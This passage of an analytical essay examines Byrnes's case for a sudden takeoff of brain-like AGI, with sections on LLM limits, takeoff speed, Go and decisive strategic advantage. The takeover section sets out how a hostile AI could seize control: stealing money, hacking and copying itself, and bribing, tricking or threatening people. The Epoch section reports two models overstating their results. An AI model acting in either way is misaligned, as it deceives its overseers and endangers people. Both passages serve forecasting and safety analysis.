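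Experiments have given conflicting results. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without this training could generally solve the same problems as their trained counterparts if they got about a thousand attempts. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the same year that the untrained version never solved some problems at all. Byrnes suspects that those problems just took many steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps and the untrained model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It then succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, the model succeeds 36 per cent of the time, though it could already take every step before training. He adds that all these experiments used older, openly available models, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

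The 20-step example weakens Byrnes's conclusion more than he allows. A model that becomes reliable at old ways of thinking can go from hopeless to useful, and a user can't tell it from a model that has learned a new one. Much of research may consist of long chains of moves that somebody already knows. If so, Byrnes could be right about imitation, and the ceiling on what language models can do could still be far above anything people have yet worked out.

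### The Riemann hypothesis

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes expected LLMs to be helpful research tools in the search for a new kind of AI, in the same category as Google or PyTorch, a programming library that most AI researchers use. His remarks about the Riemann hypothesis in that essay weren't a forecast of what LLMs could do with it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model and "judicious and patient prompting". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem matched a statement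 of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and had run the proof through several independent checking programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that they assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He proposed combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work to a case that resembled that setting. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov used functions that vanish several times over at the same point, and this has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction in number theory. Claude worked out how long the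 chain should be. By the end it was well ahead of Alpöge, who is still trying to understand parts of the proof.

Putting that contribution in the same category as Google's would be odd. The number theory blogger Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge is perhaps the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October suggests that skilled prompting isn't always necessary. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each.

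It is harder to decide whether the proof exceeded Byrnes's ceiling. In July he had argued that mathematicians who read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture weren't learning the way a teenager does over years of textbooks, because the disproof fitted into concepts they already had. Much of this argument applies to the Riemann proof, which draws on many published results. Mathematics and software also both have the combination he thinks suits LLMs best, an enormous stock of human work and a way to check answers automatically.

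But mathematicians had expected a proof to need something new. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether Alpöge's proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Mathematicians have also been slow to absorb it. In Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself doesn't prove. The proof could be hard to absorb because of its length or because of its ideas, and only the second would count against Byrnes.

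The proof shows how unreliable intuitions about LLMs' limits have been. Expert forecasters had put a 10 per cent chance on anyone, human or AI, solving another of the seven Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, by the end of 2026. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. Byrnes made no such forecast, and he admits that he finds it tricky to turn his view into predictions. In July he was confident that LLMs could not manage all three of wiping out humanity, developing technology centuries beyond ours and colonising the galaxy, but he only leaned towards thinking that they could not do the first. Almost any single achievement, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is compatible with that position. The new proof therefore weakens his claim about LLMs' limits less than it might seem to, but partly because that claim rules out so little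 that anyone could observe before it was too late.

### Longer tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams leaves open the opposite possibility, that models could settle the hardest questions in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

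The best-known measure of progress on practical work is the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes 6.2 doublings, so at that pace LLMs would get there in 22 months, around September 2028.

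This trend shows no sign of levelling off, which counts against the view that LLMs will plateau soon. It is weaker evidence against the kind of ceiling Byrnes expects, because METR's tasks are largely software and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where he expects LLMs to do well. A skilled person also spends those 27 hours using concepts she already has. Byrnes's own test is building a company from nothing, which takes years and requires the founder to learn a business that nobody has written about. If the horizon grows to a year and models still can't run such a project, he will have been right about a limit that METR's tasks don't measure. If they can, the distinction between combining old ideas and building up new ones will matter very little in practice.

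### LLMs as the discoverers

LLMs could disrupt the scenario by finding the algorithm for superintelligence, even if they don't become superintelligent themselves. Byrnes doubts that they will do more than help find it. He also says he isn't sure he cares, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whether people or LLMs make it, and nearly all other safety researchers already work on what happens before it.

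The second reply is reasonable for someone who works on alignment, where the danger is much the same either way. For governance, it matters a good deal who makes the discovery. A few large companies hold the strongest LLMs, and outsiders couldn't use the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis. If such models find the algorithm, the first group to have it will probably be one that governments already know about, with data centres they can locate. Published models would help small groups too, but later.

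Byrnes's own premises make this route more likely than he suggests. He thinks that the algorithm is simple and that a full training run on it costs about as much as a used car. An AI could then write thousands of candidate programs, run small versions on ordinary chips and see which learn fastest. LLMs have done best on problems much like this, where solutions can be tested with little computing power. But Byrnes also claims that an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm would perform no better than existing methods, so a search that keeps whatever scores highest would discard it. A correct theory of the cortex would give the AI a reason to keep working on such a version, but nobody has such a theory for LLMs to imitate.

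Epoch ran something close to a direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still fell short of it.

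The result counts against Yudkowsky's extrapolation, since the gain from a training method can be tested. It also fits Byrnes's view that LLMs are weakest where they have to come up with a method nobody has described. However, the sample is small, with only two models and one method, and both models were older than the best ones of late 2026. The gap between their scores also suggests that performance on this task depends heavily on the model. About a thousand people have spent years looking for better training methods, so achieving 15 per cent of the gain from one of their successes on a modest budget is not negligible.

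Byrnes expects even successful LLMs to lack people's ability to make progress without an outside check on their work. A reader showed him a system in which LLMs improved by learning from their own proofs, and compared it to how mathematics progresses. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean to check the proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without a proof checker. The contrast is fair, but it matters less for a search over learning algorithms, where human researchers would depend as much as LLMs on running a program to find out whether it learns.

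### Merging the two

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different possibility in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He suggested that someone will have a weaker version of the new algorithm before anyone has a complete one, and that companies may combine it with LLMs, joining and improving the existing trend. The new learner would then start with all of the LLM's knowledge instead of from nothing, and the change would probably look less abrupt from outside.

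Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder the learner. His model of the brain, in which a thought lasts only if it promises reward, suggests a possible reason. A pretrained network instead produces a thought because people tend to write such things. If the learner shares the network's weights, the network keeps supplying habits that reward never justified, and the learner has fewer occasions to work things out for itself.

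DeepMind's game-playing programs provide evidence for both men. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, entirely by self-play, and trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. The imitator predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day and went on to play far better. In StarCraft II, by contrast, AlphaStar was much weaker when DeepMind left human games out of its training. In Go, a program can play millions of perfectly simulated games against itself, each ending in a clear result. StarCraft has far more possible actions at each moment, and random exploration rarely finds a sensible strategy. Running a company or a laboratory resembles StarCraft more than Go, which supports Greenblatt's view.

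Companies could also keep the LLM separate from the brain-like learner. The LLM could write the learner's training environments, answer its questions and draft its code without putting imitated habits into the learner's weights. Byrnes already expects a brain-like AGI to learn from books and videos, so he has no obvious reason to object to it learning from an LLM too. His remaining objection is that the LLM might add very little. If the algorithm is as powerful as he thinks, it would learn the same things from a few more weeks of reading.

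Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AI companies could develop a new method faster than the transformer was developed into ChatGPT. That took five years, but he thinks researchers spent most of them scaling up, which the companies wouldn't have to do again. He also expects researchers to already have several proposals when LLMs stall and to try them all within a few months. He assumes that the companies know about the new method and that it benefits from their chips. Byrnes rejects both assumptions, the second because he thinks a few chips will be enough.

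### Dates

These disagreements feed into forecasts that use different words for the finish line, so their dates don't compare exactly.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | June 2025 | Superintelligence from a new kind of algorithm | Probably in 5 to 25 years, so 2030 to 2050 |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | LLMs scale to AGI, assuming that AGI comes before 2035 | 65% |
| Alexander | May 2026 | An advance as large as the transformer | 25% within three years |
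| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a sharp change from the group's earlier forecasts, in which even the forecaster who expected the earliest date gave AI only even odds of replacing the best researchers before 2029. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But that speed-up could come from writing code and running experiments faster, without LLMs having original ideas, in which case it would slow down once ideas ran short.

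Greenblatt's 65 per cent estimate leaves a chance of more than a third that AGI will need something beyond LLMs, even if it comes within ten years. That is a high chance for one of Byrnes's more persistent critics to allow. But a heavily modified LLM could count as something beyond LLMs as easily as Byrnes's algorithm could, and Greenblatt made the estimate before the results of 2026.

Alexander's rule of thumb, which requires no knowledge of brains, puts the chance of an advance as large as the transformer between May 2026 and the end of 2027 at 1 − 9/10.6, or about 15 per cent. By the start of 2035 the chance is about even. Only some such advances would be brain-like, so the chance of Byrnes's algorithm arriving is lower in both cases. If the AI Futures Project is right about LLMs, the new algorithm will very probably come too late to be first. If LLMs become very good at checkable work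 but stall there, the algorithm has many more years to arrive, and researchers will have better mathematical assistants than ever to help them look for it.

Byrnes's scenario depends on LLMs not reaching superintelligence first. His range for the brain-like algorithm starts in 2030, so he never claimed that it would arrive before LLMs if they got there by 2028. In 2025 he wrote that people would probably find out "quite soon" whether LLMs could reach superintelligence, which on the AI Futures Project's dates means within about a year.

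## How sudden the takeoff would be

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that if LLMs stall and someone finds the algorithm he has in mind, going from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. By his reading, the figure in *AI 2027* is millions of person-years.

His estimate of 30 person-years leaves out the invention of the method, which he expects to be hard, and all the work on it while it can only run toy demonstrations. The count starts when a system does something that hints at AGI, such as helping with AI research, opening up a huge new market or just seeming visibly intelligent. LLMs passed that threshold long ago. They also raised it for later methods, because a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something LLMs can't. Decades of slow progress in neuroscience therefore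 aren't evidence against the estimate. Nobody can test it in advance either, because it is compatible with any amount of gradual improvement below the threshold.

### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff mainly because he thinks intelligence has a simple core. He also argues that an LLM gets much of human skill by copying, whereas a learner that doesn't imitate has to develop all of it on its own. Such a learner won't impress anybody until it can use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't, and Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it before that point. He compares it to programs like AlphaZero, which take a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player but then need little more than extra training to become far better than any human.

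A commenter pointed out that people also get most of their skills from other people. A physics student covers in a few years what took physicists centuries, then slows down when they reach problems nobody has solved. A brain-like learner with a library might do the same. The AlphaZero example can't settle this, because AlphaZero had no books about Go to learn from.

A programmer could also improve on the brain by adding neurons, running them faster, and giving the system more curiosity and less interest in status and gossip. Copies of the system could merge what each had learned. None of this requires a new theory of intelligence, but some of it requires more hardware. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind, the ten H100s that he expects researchers to train on could run a hundred minds at human speed, or one mind a hundred times faster. The million von Neumanns he imagines would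 need 100,000 H100s just to think at human speed, which would cost about $240,000 an hour to rent. His best guess for the computing power per mind would cut both figures to a tenth. Either way, the first superintelligence would be small until somebody, perhaps the system itself, got more chips.

Byrnes also argues that a slow takeoff would need a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on details, he argues, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which should become much more useful once somebody understands the brain's method in outline. But nobody has built such a system, so it isn't surprising that nobody can name its bottleneck. Greenblatt replied that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and that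 they still took many years of research.

The calendar estimate depends on training runs taking only a couple of weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to speed up the program early instead of waiting a year for each result. The developers could choose to go slowly, but only if they were well ahead of everyone else and kept the algorithm secret. He thinks going slowly would add months at best.

### Speed without self-improvement

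Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom didn't mean the formula as an exact measure, but counting effort in person-years makes it concrete. If the whole improvement takes 30 person-years, 15 researchers can finish it in two years without any help from AI. If it takes two million person-years, a company with a thousand researchers would need 2,000 years. In that case, a sudden takeoff is possible only if AI greatly enlarges the workforce.

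In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that a company whose AI has just taken over all its AI research could run 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would match a million researchers and do two million person-years of work in two years, or sooner as they improved themselves. He discussed this possibility on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, but the host doubted it because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow such a system down.

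Byrnes and Greenblatt can therefore both expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. In Greenblatt's account, the optimisation power comes from capable AI systems already at work in large data centres. In Byrnes's account, recalcitrance is low enough for the small team that had the unimpressive version to finish the work.

### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that people usually have a poor version of a technology before they have a good one, and they use the poor one. He would apply this to each item on Byrnes's list of improvements. Size, speed and copying are available before a system reaches human level as well as after, so developers could use them to make up for whatever the system lacks. The system would then be useful, and the economy would start to change, well before superintelligence. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual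 if world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Byrnes does not expect the four-year doubling to come first.

He replies that any one ingredient might be easy to add early, but if all of them were, superintelligence would arrive at once. A gradual takeoff therefore needs at least one that is slow to add. Greenblatt suggests efficiency, because he expects early versions to need about a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime. Companies would run them on their largest clusters, and progress would depend on how fast researchers improved the program and factories made more chips. He concedes that the first part could go quickly if the data centres built for LLMs were still standing. He also thinks developers could mix the new method with imitation, making it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability.

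Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are a recent example of a new method joining an existing trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by these models. Companies were using the new method throughout. But reasoning models are LLMs with an extra stage of training, so they are a better precedent for Greenblatt's mixture than for a learner that starts from random weights.

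Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. A commenter under Byrnes's essay cited an argument about work that is expensive to check. As long as an AI occasionally makes serious errors, an employer has to pay people to review everything it does, so better AI can't bring the total cost below the cost of the reviewers. When the AI becomes reliable enough to go unreviewed, that remaining cost disappears almost at once. Employment might therefore change abruptly even if the AI's error rate fell smoothly.

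### Counting in standard deviations

Greenblatt also tries to measure the distance in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people in a field differ in ability. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone 2 SD above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone 4 SD above ranks 63rd, and 5 SD is just beyond the best person.

He takes a skilled human as 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman system as 7.5 SD above the median, which is 3 SD better than the best human. The gap between them is 5.5 SD. Dividing 5.5 by the number of SD gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute gives the number of tenfold increases needed to cross the gap. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a program that does the same job with a tenth of the arithmetic also counts as a tenfold increase.

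The table shows what the gap would cost at three rates. The last column assumes that Byrnes is right that a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP ($13,000 in rented chips) produces AI at the level of a skilled human. It also assumes that the whole increase comes from hardware.

| SD gained per tenfold increase | Source of the rate | Tenfold increases needed | Total increase | Rent for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
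| 1.2 | Recent LLMs | 4.6 | 38,000 times | $510 million |
| 2 | AlphaGo Zero, low estimate | 2.75 | 560 times | $7.5 million |
| 4 | AlphaGo Zero, high estimate | 1.4 | 24 times | $320,000 |

Greenblatt gives 30 to 300 times for the two AlphaGo rates, a slightly narrower range than exact division gives. For AI that has just matched the best people, he expects about 1.2.

That figure comes from human exams. GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on tests such as the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than the one before at competitive programming, and he thinks each step was a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute. He describes the result as a bit above 1, with huge error bars.

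Comparing people's brain sizes gives a much higher rate. A brain 12 per cent larger than average is 1 SD larger, and goes with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. Multiplying by 1.12 about 20 times gives a factor of ten, so a brain ten times larger would be 20 SD larger and go with an IQ 6 SD higher. Greenblatt lowers this to about 3 SD if a tenfold increase in training compute allows only a threefold larger network, with the rest going on more data. He puts little weight on the method because it extrapolates from differences of a few per cent to a brain ten times the normal size. Ageing and harmful mutations may also reduce both brain size and IQ, which would make size seem to matter more than it does.

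But the figure from brains should matter most for a brain-like learner. Someone who accepts Byrnes's first two premises has reason to use a rate nearer 4 than 1.2, and at that rate a small company could afford the increase. A run 24 times larger than Byrnes's would still occupy ten H100s for about a year and a half, so the team would need to rent more chips or make the program more efficient.

Greenblatt's less efficient starting point changes the result much more. If matching the top experts takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at about $200 million, a basement group could not pay for the remaining 3 SD, which would cost $1.1 billion if each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 SD and $63 billion if it adds 1.2 SD.

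### What happened in Go

Go is the usual test case because it has an exact scale of skill and a machine went from no skill to superhuman play. Progress in Go looks slow over the whole record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Crossing the human range took over 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) found that it also took over 30 years in draughts and about 20 in StarCraft, although image recognition went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in just three years.

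Byrnes compares today's LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were useful and some way into the human range but limited by their method. On that comparison, the takeoff starts with AlphaGo. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) rates the version that beat Fan at about 3,100 Elo and the version that beat Lee at about 3,700. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* also gives Ke Jie, the best human player, a rating of about 3,700. So the new method went from beating a professional to roughly the level of the best human in five months.

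AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Colyer (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, notes that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 40 days its Elo rating reached nearly 5,200. A 400-point gap on the Elo scale means ten-to-one odds, so a player rated 3,700 would expect to beat it about once in 5,600 games.

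If the count starts at AlphaGo, progress in Go fits Byrnes's two years and roughly fits his 30 person-years. Silver and Hassabis credit 17 people with the work on AlphaGo Zero, which would come to 34 person-years if all of them had worked on nothing else for the two years after the match with Fan Hui. The hardware needed to play also fell, from 176 graphics chips for the first version to four of Google's specialised processors for the last.

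The Go comparison fits Byrnes's basement scenario much less well. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's processors and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. The training ran for 700,000 steps (Silver et al., 2018). Go is also simple enough that a short program can predict exactly what any move does to the board, so a small network can play it well, and losing a game does no harm. Greenblatt adds that the comparison implies a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. Go programs that weren't much worse than strong humans came first, and then, over a year or two, a well-funded company with vast computing power beat the best player. If general AI followed the same path, LLMs would automate a large part of human work before the new method appeared.

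The high rate in the table also comes from this record. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to slightly above the best. It gained 1.9 SD for 2.7 times the compute, or over 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt distrusts the figure because training runs lower their learning rate over time, which makes late progress look faster. He also notes that the strongest version used a larger network and needed more compute to reach the same levels. He thinks the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, crossed the human range more slowly.

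### Whether efficiency comes slowly

Greenblatt's bottleneck depends on a new method improving through a long series of small gains, as LLMs seem to have done. By one earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a brain-like algorithm needed thousands of person-years of tinkering to improve as much, 30 person-years wouldn't be nearly enough.

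After Greenblatt raised this, Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that most of the apparent gains have other explanations. He relied heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations by removing them one at a time from small training runs. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that those it hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to changes that help more in larger training runs.

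The main algorithmic improvement was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. Suppose a transformer is twice as efficient as an LSTM in a small run and 20 times as efficient in a large one. If a company switched in 2018 and then changed only the size of its runs, its algorithms would seem, by the usual method of counting, to have improved tenfold since. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between network size and the amount of training text, better learning algorithms have made LLM training less than ten times more efficient since 2018.

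His best illustration is nanochat, a small open program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with $73 of training instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), a better learning algorithm (5), software that makes better use of the chips (2.5), and better training text (8). Brain-like AGI would not depend on training text in this way, so he expects no long series of improvements there. It would also need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster. He concludes that people who try to do something in machine learning usually get close to the limit of efficiency quickly. He calls the evidence weak and notes that he has never trained an LLM himself.

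Other estimates differ. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the network stay the same. We can use these rates to roughly test Greenblatt's bottleneck, by calculating how long researchers would take to make an early version a thousand times more efficient.

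| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 14.7 |
| 2.8 times | Epoch, compute halving every 8 months | 6.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low | 2.5 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high | 1.7 |

The low rates that Byrnes prefers for LLMs would therefore mean a very slow takeoff if the early version were a thousand times too inefficient. He avoids this conclusion only because he rejects its premise. LLM researchers may have found small gains because they were already close to the limit, whereas a new method might start far from it and improve quickly. He estimates that careful programming alone could make a hasty first implementation about 20 times faster. To reach a thousandfold gain, the algorithm itself would have to become about 50 times more efficient, and the history of LLMs doesn't show how long that would take for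 a method that works differently.

Improvements that help only at large scale are especially hard for a small group to find. Developers corrected the balance between network size and the amount of training text only in 2022, partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such effects could support an argument for or against a rapid software-driven takeoff, depending on one's other assumptions. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power a full run needs, a small group could avoid the problem by testing everything at full scale.

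### Greenblatt's odds

In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He assumed that no larger group had built powerful AI first and that other developers had not deliberately stopped for a long time. He said he would go slightly higher in a real forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely. His estimate covers only the fast end of Byrnes's range. It excludes a team that rents a thousand chips and takes 18 months, which would still fit Byrnes's scenario.

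Greenblatt put the chance of a broader event, a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, at 10 per cent before AI can do all AI research by itself and 20 per cent before very powerful superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with perhaps 400 times the effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, that is about 3.1 standard deviations, enough to take a system from 50,000th place in a profession of two million to first. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of such an advance. He expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

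The investment boom moved Greenblatt slightly further from the basement scenario. People who expected a gradual takeoff predicted huge spending on AI before it became superhuman, while Yudkowsky's side made no particular prediction about spending and expected little economic effect. Greenblatt thinks this evidence favours the gradual view by about two to one, which would reduce an even chance of a basement takeoff to one in three. The evidence counts for less against Byrnes's view, because he expects LLMs to be profitable for a long time before a different method overtakes them.

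### Decisive strategic advantage

A system has a decisive strategic advantage if it could crush or take over all its competitors. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report on the brain's computing power, has argued for trying to prevent any AI from ever gaining that advantage. Byrnes agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to gain it, because the whole future would depend on one system's motives, but he sees no way to prevent it.

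His argument uses "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken. Examples are profitable investments, computers that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or warned. The amount depends on who is looking, since a superintelligence may find many opportunities in a market where a good trader finds none. Christiano hoped that well-behaved AIs would gradually use up these opportunities, so that none would be left for a later hostile AI.

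Byrnes thinks weaker AGIs deployed earlier would not stop a later superintelligence from taking over, because the jumps in capability would be too large. If mediocre AGIs ran on chips all over the world for five years, they would take the opportunities they could see, but the superintelligence that came next would see far more and outbid or defeat them. Adding one or more intermediate generations of genius-level AIs doesn't help, because he thinks at least one generation would still be far enough ahead to overwhelm everything before it. He also considers an AI that secures the world's computers against later AIs and then deletes itself, and replies that an AI able to do so would already have a decisive strategic advantage.

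Whether a single step ahead gives an overwhelming lead depends on how quickly AI improves with effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations (SD) per tenfold increase, a developer with ten times its rivals' effective compute would lead them by about the gap between the 50,000th and 1,400th best members of a profession of two million. That is a large lead, but not obviously enough to defeat the rest of the world. At 4 SD, the lead would be about as wide as the gap between the median professional and the 63rd best. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore depends on the same uncertain rate as the argument for a sudden takeoff.

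Even a system that can outthink everybody has to act in the physical world. A commenter argued that takeover stories rely on superintelligence making logistics trivial, usually through tiny self-replicating machines. Without them, an AI needs mines, factories, chips and electricity, all of which depend on long supply chains run by people, so an AI that destroyed civilisation would lose its own electricity within weeks. New technology would also take at least a year of experiments, because failed chemistry experiments, unlike lost games of Go, use up time and materials.

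Byrnes replied that an AI could gain control much sooner by using people. It could earn or steal money, break into computers, copy itself widely, and hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into working for it. For the period after humanity, he described a single AI as capable as von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It could salvage more chips and panels from houses and data centres, build more robots from scrap, and take as long as it needed to restart chip production with simpler, slower machines than today's factories use. The commenter, who hadn't realised that Byrnes meant off-grid solar power, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

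That concession shows that an AI could survive without people, but not that it could defeat them quickly. Byrnes pointed to Stalin, who took control of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence. The commenter answered that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful office, and took over an existing state and its industry. Another commenter thought a hostile AI would need people's help until robots ran the mines and factories, but expected people to provide it because governments and companies would accept almost anything that promised wealth and power.

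The rebuilding scenario also depends on an AGI that runs on a single chip. If the first dangerous systems needed large clusters, they couldn't copy themselves onto ordinary computers, and their developers would have more chance to notice a problem and cut the power. But if one chip is enough, any delay over supply chains or experiments gives a second group time to train its own superintelligence on equally cheap hardware. Byrnes expects the first system to use its lead to prevent this, and it would have to succeed before the method spread.

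## Who could build it and what would be seen beforehand

If a few rented chips are enough to train a superintelligence, who gets there first depends on who works out the algorithm rather than on money and hardware. Byrnes expects a small group to do this. Researchers can test ideas on toy models with a workstation instead of a data centre, so they hardly need investors. If a full training run costs $13,000, as his figures imply, a grant of $500,000 would cover 38 of them, and most experiments would be far smaller. The number of groups that could try also grows every year. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects the price of a run the size of a human lifetime to fall from $200,000 in 2025 to about $30,000 in 2030.

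Like Scott Alexander, Byrnes thinks a successor to LLMs could develop faster than they did. His reasons are that it would not need huge data centres and that a large workforce of specialists already exists. He also doesn't count obscurity against a method, since deep learning itself was obscure as recently as 2012.

The example of 2012 only partly supports his case. That year three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. But Google bought their company within six months and hired them, and getting from AlexNet to GPT-4 took a decade and enormous computing clusters.

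Toy models may also fail to show that a design is promising. Another commenter pointed out that transformers beat older networks at recognising images only once the task is hard enough, and suspected that a brain-like design would likewise show no advantage below a certain size. If so, researchers with one or two graphics cards would discard the right idea because it looked no better than the wrong ones.

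### Why few people would notice

Most people learned what LLMs could do when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Byrnes expects no such release for the new method. Its developers could do without the revenue, and they might also hold the system back for safety or ethical reasons. He thinks a program that works on the brain's principles would have a much stronger claim to consciousness than an LLM. The developers would want to study it first, and superintelligence might arrive while they were still doing so. He allows that an early version might earn money in robotics, but it would look to outsiders like any other robotics product.

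The argument about revenue does not really depend on cheap hardware, because generous funding has the same effect. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has raised billions without a clear plan to sell anything. A developer could therefore keep quiet even if training were expensive. Byrnes's claim that the developers might hardly use the system themselves is weaker. An AI that can do research is immediately useful to researchers, and it would be unusual for them not to use it in their own program. Byrnes can avoid this objection only if the useful stage is very short.

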